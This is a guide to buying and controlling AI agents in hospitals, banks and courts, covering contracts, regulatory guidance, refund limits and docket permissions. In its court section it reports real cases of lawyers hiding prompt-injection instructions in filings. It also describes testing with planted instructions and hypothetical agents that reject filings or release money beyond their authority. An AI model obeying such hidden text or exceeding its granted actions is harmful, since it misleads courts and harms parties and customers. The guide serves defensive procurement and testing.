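The guide rates AI products as low, medium, high or critical impact, and gives each product the highest rating that applies to any part of the workflow. Supporting a clinician's decision is rated medium and AI-driven triage is rated high, so an agent that does both is rated high.

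An alternative method gives up to three points each for potential harm, influence on clinical decisions, autonomy, data sensitivity and the risk of unequal treatment. The referral agent might score 2 on each of the first three, 3 on data sensitivity and 1 on unequal treatment. Its total of 10 would put it in the high band (9 to 12). If it could take clinical actions without human approval, it would be rated critical whatever its total.

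The guide lists 101 questions. Seven are for staff who want to buy an AI product, 25 are general questions for vendors and 69 are specific to AI. The questions cover patient information thoroughly, including whether every outside model company has signed a business associate agreement. They also cover bias, prompt injection and decisions made without human involvement.

Some of the guide's questions relate to the risks of an agent but don't cover them. The guide asks whether user permissions depend on a person's role, but a vendor will answer about doctors and clerks rather than the agent's own account. It asks which outside models and services the vendor uses, but not who at the hospital can connect another tool. It asks whether logs cover the AI's outputs, but not whose names the logs record. It has no question about how authority passes from one agent to another.

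The 17 sample contract clauses have a similar gap. The clause on scope limits how the hospital may use the product but doesn't limit what the product may do in the hospital's records. Another clause lets the vendor process patient information only as specified in an attached exhibit. A hospital could use that exhibit to list the agent's exact rights.

The clause on updates is more useful as written. It requires 30 days' notice and a trial in the hospital's test system, and lets the hospital delay or reject an update that fails its checks. According to the guide, major updates sometimes return customers' settings to the vendor's defaults. Such a reset could change the referral agent's setting from "draft only" back to "place order". Another nine provisions are for the business associate agreement. They include notice within two days of discovering an AI-related breach and disposal of any model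 that may contain patient information.

The guide discusses agents directly in Phase 3, where it calls them "a new category of insider". It tells hospitals to give each agent its own identity, manage its credentials as strictly as those of privileged accounts and watch for unusual behaviour. It says AI should recommend changes to medication and orders, not carry them out. Testers should confirm that the agent has only the rights it needs.

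This is good advice, but it comes after the hospital has signed the contract. If the hospital then learns that its record system has no role narrower than "edit orders", it can still refuse to go live, but it has lost most of its bargaining power. It should ask in Phase 1 for an export of the agent's rights. Even in Phase 3, the guide doesn't cover who may add tools, what happens when a tool's description changes or which rights pass to a second agent.

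The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026) announced a companion guide in June that covers AI governance more broadly, including autonomous agents. The council advises using the two together.

### Joint Commission certification

The Joint Commission, which sets standards for US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit founded by clinicians, published joint guidance in September 2025. According to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, the guidance recommends AI policies, monitoring and local validation (testing a product in the hospital's own setting).

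In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on that guidance (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). The coalition released playbooks alongside it, including one on overseeing vendors. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the certification assesses how an organisation governs AI, not individual products or uses. A certified hospital could still buy an agent that can sign orders, so buyers can learn little about an agent from its vendor's list of certified customers.

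### How many hospitals test AI themselves

The best figures on local testing come from the American Hospital Association's 2024 technology survey, which ran from April to September. About 51% of non-federal acute care hospitals responded. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, from the federal office for health technology (ASTP/ONC), weighted the answers to represent hospitals nationally. The table shows, among hospitals using predictive AI, the share that had evaluated most or all of their models on local data.

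| Hospitals | Accuracy | Bias | Performance after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Using the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Using another record vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

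Whether a hospital belongs to a health system matters far more than its size. Part of the reason may be that the survey counted tests on data from either the hospital or its health system, so tests by one team at headquarters could count for a dozen hospitals.

These figures probably overstate how well hospitals would test a purchased agent. Hospitals reported the figures themselves and included models they had built. The figures also cover predictive models, such as a score for the risk of readmission, which don't book or order anything. Hospitals in the 2023 survey were less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than those for clinical care, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Hospitals could easily give a referral agent less scrutiny because it looks like office software.

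Hospitals have adopted a lot more AI since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the survey's 2025 edition, which had a 55% response rate. It found that 77% used generative AI, which writes text such as visit notes. After accounting for other differences, critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but not significantly less likely to use generative AI. The paper doesn't report on local testing, so it doesn't show whether testing has kept up with adoption.

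Small hospitals also have less data to test with. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2026), a review of published research, found that limited data volume and quality weaken the evaluation of predictive models. Suppose 2% of the 60-bed hospital's referrals are urgent, which is 40 a year. Even if the agent handled all 40 correctly, its failure rate on urgent referrals could plausibly be as high as 7%. The hospital would need to write extra test cases or share test cases with neighbouring hospitals.

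### What a small hospital can demand

Small hospitals often get their AI from the company that supplies their record system. In the 2024 survey, 90% of critical access hospitals that used predictive AI had models from their record vendor, while 36% had models from other companies. A 60-bed hospital can't credibly threaten to replace its record system over one AI feature, and the vendor is unlikely to rewrite its standard contract for a hospital that size.

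But the hospital can leave the agent switched off, which the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends in its sample policy until a governance committee has reviewed it. The hospital should then concentrate on requests that cost the vendor very little:

- an export of the agent's rights in the hospital's own system
- a day in a test system, with about 30 old referrals and a few planted instructions
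- the names of the companies that receive patient information, with confirmation that each has signed an agreement
- a setting that allows booking but blocks orders
- release notes before each update, and time to check the settings afterwards

A small hospital will probably have to go without special liability terms and a full history of the training data. It may also be unable to reject updates if the vendor runs one version for everyone. In that case, it could ask for the agent to stay off after each update until staff have checked its settings. The council's guide tells small and rural organisations to start with essential baseline questions, but doesn't mark which of its 101 questions those are.

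Low volume makes the agent's work easier to check. The hospital gets about eight referrals per working day, so a clerk who spends three minutes checking each booking would finish in 24 minutes, and a nurse could confirm the urgency of every referral. A hospital system with 200,000 referrals a year would need a large team to do this. If the vendor refuses the requests, the small hospital can still let the agent suggest appointments while the clerk books them.

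Small hospitals could also use outside help with testing. Paige Nong, who helped analyse the 2025 survey, has suggested that technical support for AI could be modelled on the regional centres that once helped hospitals adopt electronic records.

### Questions to ask

The revealing answers below are for the referral agent.

| Question | Evasive answer | Revealing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent's account sign or release an order? | "A clinician is always in control." | "No, the record system refuses. But a draft scan order does hold a scanner slot for 24 hours." |
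| How does it decide which patient a fax is about? | "Our matching is highly accurate." | "The name, birth date and phone number must agree, or a clerk decides. It got one of your 30 test referrals wrong." |
| Who decides how urgent a referral is? | "The AI prioritises patients intelligently." | "A nurse confirms every rating. In our last test, the agent marked two of 40 urgent referrals as routine." |
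| What happens to a referral it can't read or thinks is a duplicate? | "Nothing gets lost." | "It goes on a list for your clerks. The agent can't close a referral." |
| Can a fax make it send patient information to a new number? | "We use secure fax." | "No, it replies only to numbers in your directory. Any clerk can edit that directory, so you may want to restrict it." |
| Which parts of the record does it read? | "Only what it needs." | "For booking, contact and insurance details. For orders, also allergies, medicines and a year of test results. Here is the log from your trial." |
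| Which companies receive patient information? | "We are fully HIPAA compliant." | "Three, and all have signed agreements. We haven't checked any tool that your staff add." |
| Which functions do you consider medical devices? | "The FDA doesn't regulate our product." | "None as you would use it. We turned off the reading of heart tracings because that would change the answer." |
| How do patients get booked when the agent is down? | "We guarantee 99.9% uptime." | "Faxes still reach your own inbox, and clerks can book from there. Check for half-finished bookings first." |

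## Financial firms

Banks usually have staff who review suppliers and a list of the suppliers they depend on, and examiners check both. Few hospitals or courts have as much in place when they buy an agent. Regulators have pressed banks about their suppliers for decades because outside companies run many banks' account and payment systems. But most of the rules concern companies that supply software or staff, and an agent with access to customers' money isn't clearly either.

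Suppose a bank receives 4,000 disputes a month from cardholders who say a shop charged them twice, never sent the goods or took a payment they hadn't agreed to. The bank wants an agent that reads each complaint, looks up the payment, asks the merchant for evidence and decides the dispute. The agent can refund the customer, then try to recover the money from the merchant through a claim called a chargeback.

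### US rules

The 2023 interagency guidance on third-party risk management applies to an AI agent's vendor as it does to any other supplier. Comments on its proposed replacement close on 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

Under the 2023 guidance, banks should list all their suppliers and watch most closely those that support critical activities. According to Morrison Foerster, the proposal would drop the "critical activities" category and let banks leave low-risk suppliers off the list, including those that do administrative or clerical work. A bank might treat answering complaints as clerical and leave out the vendor of a dispute agent that pays refunds. Under the proposal, a relationship is higher-risk if disrupting it could lead to a non-trivial breach of the law or material harm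 to the bank's finances. That test suits a payment system that might go down, but a dispute agent could do more damage by paying the wrong people while it is running normally.

Regulators also give banks guidance on checking their models, such as the statistical methods they use to estimate loan losses. They rewrote it in April 2026 and left out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes the guidance's next sentence, in which the regulators tell banks to use their own risk management to set controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. The omission therefore doesn't exempt an agent from review, though a vendor might tell a bank that it does.

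For much of 2026, the federal agencies excluded agents from their guidance. State attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach, Pape (2026) reported in September in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that covers agents. The framework follows a recent executive order in calling AI "super intelligence", but the term includes ordinary AI products.

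The OCC suggests that controls could depend on how much harm an agent might do rather than how advanced its technology is. In its example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent can do, which data and systems it can reach, and who or what can start it. The bank may also treat the agent's permissions and tools as things an attacker could exploit.

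These points come close to what a buyer needs to know. The framework creates no requirements, but a bank can still use it to predict what an examiner will ask. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own set of questions, documents and risk tiers, published in September by their umbrella group.

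FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, first discussed the risks of agents in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* points out that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An experienced dispute clerk might know that one airline always sends its evidence late.

FINRA's next annual report went further. Its suggested practices include narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. A brokerage that followed this advice could let an agent prepare a refund but not pay it. The OCC's framework does not rule out agents that make payments. FINRA's approach seems right for account changes,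 because they can help a thief take everything. For small refunds, tight limits in the payment system may be enough.

### The EU and Singapore

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services and report it to their regulator. Each contract must describe the service and where the supplier processes data. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm needs a plan for ending the contract. Rules that the European Commission added in 2025 require firms to assess important subcontractors for these services. Suppliers must give notice of material changes to their subcontracting, and the firm can object.

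For the dispute agent, the register would show the vendor and probably the company that runs the model. It wouldn't show that the agent can pay refunds, because the register lists services and suppliers, not access rights. The bank could list those rights in the contract's description of the service. If a clerk connects an outside tool by accepting its terms online, the bank may have a new contract that belongs in the register, but the person who keeps the register won't know about it.

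Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued final guidelines on AI risk in October 2026 that explicitly cover agents at all financial institutions and take effect in October 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial firms proposed safeguards that operate while an agent is carrying out financial tasks, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). The right time to check a refund is while the agent is handling it, since nobody knows the amount or recipient when the bank approves the product.

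### Industry questionnaires

FS-ISAC, which financial firms use to share information about cyber threats, published a vendor assessment for generative AI in 2024. Under the assessment, riskier uses get more checking, so a tool that handles customers' accounts is checked more thoroughly than one that drafts advertisements. The assessment predates most commercial agents, so a bank should add its own questions about permissions, tools and delegation.

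The US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in February 2026. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, developed it from NIST's general AI framework. The Treasury framework has 230 control objectives, and how many apply to a firm depends on how far it has adopted AI. That measure could understate the risk at a small firm whose only AI product can pay refunds.

Multimodal's *AI Vendor Due-Diligence Questionnaire for Credit Unions* (2026) covers agents more directly. Five of its 40 questions are about them, including what the agent can do alone, which tools and permissions it has, and who can shut it down. Multimodal sells an agent product to credit unions and says it can answer all 40 questions well for that product, so a buyer should expect the list to favor it.

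| Source | Permissions | Tools | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 third-party guidance | The supplier's own controls | Suppliers and subcontractors | Subcontractors, not authority to act |
| April 2026 model risk guidance | Excludes agents | Excludes agents | Excludes agents |
| OCC framework | Permitted actions, data and systems | Tool access as a security risk | Who or what may start the agent |
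| FINRA's suggestions, as Almazora reports them | Narrow access, with none to payment systems | Not stated | Activity logs |
| DORA | A description of the service | Technology services under contract | Subcontractors, not authority to act |
| Multimodal | Actions, hard limits and permissions | Which tools the agent has, but not who can add one | Logs of every action, but not on whose authority |

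### Separating duties and limiting refunds

Banks separate duties so that no employee can both request a payment and approve it. An agent that reads a complaint, judges it and pays the refund combines these jobs. Adding a second agent that reads the same complaint would not properly separate them.

Without relying on the complaint, the payment system can confirm that the original payment exists, that nobody has already refunded it, that the refund is no larger than the payment, and that the money is going back to the same account. The agent should not be able to change a customer's contact details or its own limits. These controls prevent the agent from paying a stranger, but it can still refund a customer who is lying.

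The merchant may lie too, since both sides have money at stake and write text that the agent reads. A merchant could hide a line in a delivery receipt telling the agent that the customer has withdrawn the complaint. The bank should therefore test the agent by planting instructions in merchants' evidence as well as in customers' complaints.

The table shows what dishonest customers could collect under three sets of limits if the agent treated every claim as true. Each customer disputes 40 payments of $45 on the same day.

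| Who is lying | $50 limit per refund | Plus $150 per customer in 90 days | Plus $5,000 a day for the whole bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer | $1,800 | $135 | $135 |
| 200 customers working together | $360,000 | $27,000 | $5,000 a day |

The limit per customer prevents most of the loss. It has to cover all of a customer's cards, or somebody with four cards could collect four times as much. The daily cap only spreads the $27,000 over about a week unless somebody investigates why the agent keeps reaching it. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework also addresses outside agents that use a bank's channels. A customer's own agent could file 40 disputes in a minute, so the bank may see such surges from honest customers too.

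Suppose 3,000 of the 4,000 disputes are for $50 or less, and the agent decides to pay 2,400 of them at an average of $30. It would pay out about $2,400 on an ordinary day, leaving room under the cap. Staff would handle the 1,000 larger disputes.

None of these limits helps the 600 customers whose small claims the agent would refuse. The bank saves money on each wrong refusal, and a customer may drop a $30 claim rather than dispute it, so mistakes could continue for months. A person should confirm every refusal. At ten minutes each, this would take 100 hours a month.

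A queue can also make a bank miss a legal deadline. For debit cards, US rules generally give a bank ten business days to investigate a reported error. The bank can take longer, up to 90 days for a shop purchase, if it provisionally credits the customer's account. Staff therefore need an alert well before the tenth business day for any dispute that the daily cap has held back.

### Records an examiner can replay

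In March, an examiner may ask why the agent refused a customer's claim in December. Running the agent again won't settle the question, especially if the vendor has replaced the model. The bank needs to have saved enough for the examiner to follow the original decision:

- the complaint, the merchant's evidence and the payment record, as they were at the time
- the versions of the model, its instructions and the bank's refund policy
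- every tool request and result, in order
- each limit the payment system checked, and whether the refund passed
- the name of any employee who approved or changed the decision
- the letter to the customer

The record should also show whose authority the agent used. A customer can ask for a refund but can't authorise one, so the record should name the manager who is responsible for the refund policy.

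When a US bank investigates a reported debit card error and finds none, it must explain its findings and, if the customer asks, provide the documents it relied on. A model's closing summary of its reasons isn't one of those documents. Banks must also keep, for two years, evidence that they followed these rules, so a bank whose vendor deletes logs after 90 days will have a gap in its evidence unless it exports them first.

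The bank can test all this during the trial by giving an old refusal to an auditor who has never seen the product. If the auditor can't work out what happened within an hour, an examiner probably can't either.

### Software licence or outsourced service?

In *Agentic AI changes supplier due diligence for financial services firms, say experts*, the law firm Pinsent Masons argues that agents blur the boundary between software and outsourcing, so due diligence has to change. When a bank licenses dispute software, its own staff make the decisions, whereas outsourcing disputes leaves the decisions to another company's staff. An agent is licensed as software but does the outsourced work.

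A bank is responsible for its dispute agent whether it classes the agent as software or outsourcing, but in practice the label often decides who reviews the purchase. A software review covers security, uptime and the licence. An outsourcing review also covers who supervises the work, how the bank samples its quality and how the bank could take the work back. A bank that treats the agent as software may never ask these additional questions.

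It could be hard for the bank's staff to take the work back from the agent. With the agent running, the bank needs about three people for larger disputes and refusals. Without it, the bank would need eight or nine people to handle 4,000 disputes at 20 minutes each. If it has let the other staff go, it can't switch the agent off for long. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that US and European regulators are already examining whether banks could recover from serious disruptions.

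The change can also happen at a supplier the bank already uses. Yvonne Dunn of Pinsent Masons advises firms to find out whether a supplier now uses agents for tasks that people used to do, and what role people still have. A bank that outsourced its chargebacks to a company with 15 clerks might find that an agent now does the work and three clerks watch it, even though nothing in the bank's own systems has changed.

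Dunn expects customers to want automatic stops where people only supervise the agent or play no part. These would disable the agent if its confidence score fell too low or if it tried something outside strict limits. The limits are safer, because an agent that accepts a forged receipt may still have a high confidence score. A payment system can block a $60 refund that exceeds the limit, whatever the score.

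Dunn's colleague Luke Scanlon recommends a separate review of AI security that covers resistance to prompt injection and the supplier's plan for AI incidents. Their firm also advises customers to focus more on how a supplier checks its outputs, controls data and keeps people involved than on the model's code. That is sensible for most banks because they couldn't learn much from the code.

### A large bank and a credit union

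Federal bank regulators can examine companies that provide technology services to banks. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises US credit unions, has no such power over credit unions' vendors. The Government Accountability Office confirmed this in 2025, according to Multimodal. The NCUA has joined the proposed third-party guidance, but guidance to credit unions won't give it that power.

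A large bank shouldn't rely too heavily on its regulator's power, because examiners may never have visited a young company that sells agents. The bank's main advantages are its own security team, a realistic test system and enough business to make the vendor answer its questions.

A credit union may have none of these, and its examiners may not press it to check the agent. Jeffrey Staw, an executive at Firefighters First Credit Union, told Multimodal that examiners were asking for an AI policy and some documents, but not yet for a demonstration of how agents work.

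Many small institutions also depend on a core provider, the company that runs their main account system. Campbell (2026) reports in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* that regulators say these companies sometimes offer little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. If the core provider also sells the agent, the institution may be asking the same company to both grant and limit the agent's access.

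Credit unions could share the work. Under the proposed guidance, institutions may join a consortium to manage supplier risk, according to Morrison Foerster. Twenty credit unions with the same core provider could write one set of test disputes, pay for one security test and compare answers. Each would still have to export its own agent's rights, because settings differ. A credit union with 60 disputes a month could also have an employee approve every refund, which would take ten hours a month at ten minutes each.

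### Questions to ask

The revealing answers below are for the dispute agent.

| Question | Evasive answer | Revealing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent both judge a dispute and pay it? | "Every refund passes multiple checks." | "Yes, up to $50. The payment system checks that the payment exists and that nobody has refunded it. It can't tell whether the customer is lying." |
| How much could one customer collect? | "Our fraud detection is industry-leading." | "$150 in 90 days across all their cards. Three people in one household could collect $450." |
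| What happens to disputes after the agent reaches its daily cap? | "The platform scales automatically." | "They wait for your staff. At one bank, some waited eight business days, so we now send an alert on day five." |
| Who checks the claims it refuses? | "The AI is consistent and fair." | "Your staff confirm each one. At another bank, they overturned 31 of 600 last month." |
| Have you tested evidence from merchants? | "We scan all uploads for viruses." | "Yes. Hidden text in a receipt changed the decision in two of 200 trials, and both were refusals." |
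| Can you show us how it decided a dispute last December? | "We provide a full audit trail." | "Here are the evidence, the tool calls and the policy it used. We have retired that model, so we can't run it again." |
| Can our examiners and auditors inspect your records? | "We meet all banking regulations." | "Ours, yes. The company that runs the model gives us only an annual report." |
| Do agents now do any work that your staff used to do for us? | "We use AI to enhance our service." | "Since June, an agent has prepared your chargebacks. Three people check them." |
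| If we switch it off tomorrow, who handles the disputes? | "We have never had a major outage." | "Your staff, on the same screens. You would need eight or nine people, and you have three." |

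## Courts

Suppose a county court receives 10,000 electronic filings a month and wants an agent to sort them. The agent would read each document, compare it with what the filer typed on the form, and enter it on the docket, the court's official list of everything that has happened in a case. It would also flag defects such as a missing signature or a wrong case number.

Almost everything a court's agent reads comes from people who are trying to win, and each gains if the court treats the other side's papers badly. People act on the docket without checking it, so if an entry wrongly shows that a defendant missed a hearing, the police may arrest the defendant. Some documents are sealed, meaning that only the judge and a few others may read them. If a child's sealed medical report is on a public website for an hour, the court can't make it private again. The law also reserves some decisions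 for a judge, so a court can't give them to an agent, however well the agent performs.

### Can the agent reject a filing?

Some existing systems can accept or reject court filings automatically. Tyler Technologies' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024) describes five programs that a Texas county runs in sequence. The first picks up new filings, the second downloads and classifies them, and the third compares each document with the filer's form. The fourth accepts, returns or rejects the filing, and the fifth updates the docket. This is closer to a workflow than to an agent, but a wrong rejection does the same harm whichever system makes it.

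Suppose a tenant's lawyer files a claim at 4:50 pm on Friday, the last day the law allows. At 2 am, the court's AI agent detects a wrong case-type code and returns the filing. The lawyer corrects the code on Monday, and the claim is now dated Monday. Depending on the court's rules, the tenant may have to persuade a judge to accept the Friday filing date, or may lose the claim.

In US federal courts, a clerk must not refuse a paper solely because its form is wrong, so an agent that did so would exceed the clerk's powers. State rules vary. The safest design gives the agent's account no permission to return or reject anything. The agent flags the defect, a clerk decides what to do about it, and the filing website records a time of receipt that the agent can't change.

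Having a clerk check every filing the system returns would take very little time. In the year to April 2024, Tarrant County's system handled 31,113 filings in its county civil and probate courts and returned 448 of them, or 1.4%. At ten minutes each, checking those returns would take about 75 hours a year. Tyler doesn't report how many of the returns were correct, so the 1.4% isn't an error rate.

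Accepting a filing by mistake can do as much harm as rejecting one. Tyler Technologies' *Vision and Control* describes agents in Fulton County, Georgia, that close cases, notify the parties and trigger treasury actions in one step once somebody has paid a judgment. Lawyers routinely send judges proposed orders, which look like real orders but lack a signature. An agent that mistook a proposed order for a real one could release money on one party's authority. A debtor could also file a false notice that the creditor has been paid. The agent should therefore accept orders only from the system in which judges sign them, and check that a notice of payment came from the creditor. Tyler doesn't describe how Fulton's agents handle either problem.

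### Who decides, and who corrects the record

For the filing agent, a court could divide the work like this, subject to its own rules:

| Action | What the agent may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a filing on the docket | Enter routine filings | A clerk, when the agent is unsure |
| Return a defective filing | Flag the defect and draft a notice | A clerk, where the rules allow it |
| Excuse a late filing | Pass it on with its date | A judge |
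| Seal a document | Hold it back until a clerk looks | A judge |
| Correct a wrong entry | Propose a correction | A clerk, or a judge if the parties disagree |

When an agent corrects a docket entry, it should add a new entry and leave the old one visible to those entitled to see it, because somebody may already have relied on it. If the agent can overwrite entries, nobody can show what the docket contained before the change. The agent should also word entries neutrally, writing "Answer, received 3 March" rather than "Late answer", because the deadline may depend on when the defendant received the papers.

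A clerical mistake can lead to a judicial one. Suppose the agent enters a defendant's answer in the wrong case. The docket in the right case shows no answer, so the plaintiff asks for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the other side hasn't responded. The judge checks the docket, sees no answer and signs. A human made the decision, as the law requires, but the agent's mistake caused it. Before a judge signs a default judgment, a clerk should search all recent filings for the defendant's name, including those the agent flagged.

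### Text hidden in filings

Lawyers have already tried to influence courts' AI through prompt injection. In May 2026, a labour court in the Brazilian state of Pará fined two lawyers for hiding instructions in a petition, according to OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026). eDiscovery Today's *Lawyers Put Prompt Injection in a Document* (2026) reports that the instructions were for AI to contest the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. The opposing party normally contests a petition, so the instructions might have worked on its AI as well as the court's. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* says that Galileu, the court's AI system, identified the text during the judge's review. In July, a labour court in Bahia sanctioned another lawyer after Galileu detected a similar attempt, according to OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt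 Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

A Connecticut court caught a prompt injection without using AI. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company without a lawyer, hid instructions in a filing in white 3-point type, and a member of the court's staff noticed the extra white space. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., let the case continue but made Elliott file on paper from then on. Elliott replied with the fair point that faint text could survive when a clerk scans the paper.

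These attempts all failed, but courts learn only about the ones someone notices. 404 Media also gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT, which detected the instructions and ruled against the motion. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single test.

The filing agent's software can look for hidden text by turning each page into an image, reading the words in the image, and comparing them with the text stored in the file. A clerk should review any words that appear only in the file. Simpler filters would raise too many false alarms. A filter for invisible text would flag searchable scans, which contain an invisible copy of their own words, and a filter for suspicious phrases would flag any ruling that quotes an attack.

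The agent shouldn't delete any hidden text it finds. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* highlights the court's comparison of such text to an improper ex parte communication, a private approach to the judge that the other side can't see or answer. The text is therefore evidence, and the court should keep the original file and tell the opposing party.

None of this stops an instruction in ordinary print on page 212 of an exhibit. Narrow permissions limit the damage, since an agent that can only enter routine filings and flag defects can at worst misfile a document. The software should also clear the agent's memory after each filing, so one party's text can't affect how it treats the other party's reply.

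### What current guidance covers

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit that supports US state courts, has the most useful guidance for buyers. *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025) defines agentic AI as a system that can accomplish a goal with limited supervision. NCSC's licensing checklist recommends specifying permitted uses, prohibiting "adjudicative functions" and requiring human oversight. NCSC also advises courts to own their data and to consider what happens to records that a judge seals after the vendor has received them. It says vendors should announce model changes in advance and let the court test them. It treats vague answers about data or compliance as a warning against proceeding.

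The checklist has no item on what the agent's account can do to the docket, who can connect the agent to tools, or whose name appears on an entry. "Adjudicative functions" also needs a definition, because a vendor could sincerely regard returning a late filing as clerical. The contract should therefore list the actions the court reserves for clerks and judges.

In July 2025, the federal judiciary issued interim guidance with "general, non-technical suggestions" on the use, procurement and security of AI (Administrative Office of the United States Courts, 2025). The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, and advises users to verify everything AI produces. That advice suits a draft memo, which can be checked before anyone relies on it, but the parties may act on an agent's docket entry before a clerk verifies it.

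Each federal court has to work out the rest for itself. District judge Xavier Rodriguez said in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that the 94 federal districts have "basically 94 independent IT departments" and no common standards. In Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, he called courts "woefully deficient" in vetting AI platforms.

UNESCO published guidelines on AI for courts in December 2025, with 15 principles that include security, auditability and human oversight, according to OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*. The guidelines cover an AI system from procurement to evaluation and call for a clear allocation of responsibility. CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes them as a reference point for national and local rules. A court can use them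 to justify asking for an audit log, but it has to decide for itself what a filing agent's log should contain.

Brazil has gone further by adopting national rules for its courts in Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). Itabira Online reports that a national committee can assess AI products on the market and revise the risk categories. The annex reproduced with Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução nº 616, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) places preparatory tasks for high-risk work in the low-risk category. The misfiled answer shows how much harm a preparatory task can do when software carries it out unattended, even one like docketing that might seem to be low-risk.

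### Published results

Courts have published very little about AI agents that take actions, and most of it comes through vendors. In a survey covered by LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025), only 17% of 443 state and local court staff said their court used generative AI. A few large courts are much further along. The table includes Dallas County, described in Tyler Technologies' *Dallas County Proves AI Can Work Responsibly at Scale*, and a trial with judges, described in the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026).

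| Court | What the system does | Published result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulton County | Accepts filings, closes cases, sends notices | 93% of processing needs no person; nearly 12,000 documents a month | Error rate |
| Dallas County | Classifies, checks and processes filings | AI fully processes 90% of district family and civil filings | Error rate |
| Texas courts, in NCSC's case study | Checks filings against minimum standards | About 60% right at first, later better than people | The later accuracy figure |
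| Superior Court of Québec | Edits, translates and looks up law for judges | Fewer than ten documented hallucinations in 893 sessions and separate tests | Errors that nobody noticed |

Dallas County's 90% figure probably covers only the filing types it has automated so far, because the county also expects to double its automated volume. In Fulton County, if 1% of the documents that no person handles were wrong, that would be about 110 errors a month. Nobody outside the county can tell whether the real number is five or 500. A clerk could roughly estimate the error rate by rechecking 300 random entries a month.

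The Texas system improved because staff reviewed its decisions and corrected it, so a court that skips this stage may end up closer to the 60%. Tyler Technologies' *On the Docket* advises courts to wait until later in a project to automate complex filings that open new cases, but Fulton's Superior Court began with them. Tyler's advice seems sounder, because somebody can lose their whole claim if one of these filings is wrongly rejected.

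The clerk's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, uses AI to review applications for indigent status from people who say they can't afford court costs. The Palm Beach County Clerk of the Circuit Court & Comptroller's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025) gives no results and doesn't specify whether a person makes the decision. A buyer considering the same use should ask about both, since a wrong refusal could keep somebody out of court.

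Québec's trial is the best documented, but its nine agents only answered judges' questions and didn't change court records. The court configured them not to draft judgments or interpret the law, and acknowledged that such instructions aren't foolproof. Of the 19 judges who completed the final survey, four agreed that the agents sometimes pointed them in a wrong or misleading direction, so the documented hallucinations may be an undercount. The court also couldn't guarantee that all processing would stay in Canada, so it told judges not to enter confidential information about ongoing cases. A filing agent can't work under that restriction because it has to open a filing to find out whether it is confidential.

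### When another branch runs the technology

A court often depends on a ministry or county for its computers, and that ministry or county may be a party to its cases. Suppose a prisoner sues the county over conditions in its jail, and the county's IT office manages the AI agent that handles the court's filings. Somebody in that office could read a sealed motion, change the agent's instructions or delay the prisoner's filings. Even if nobody does, the prisoner has reason to doubt that the court is independent.

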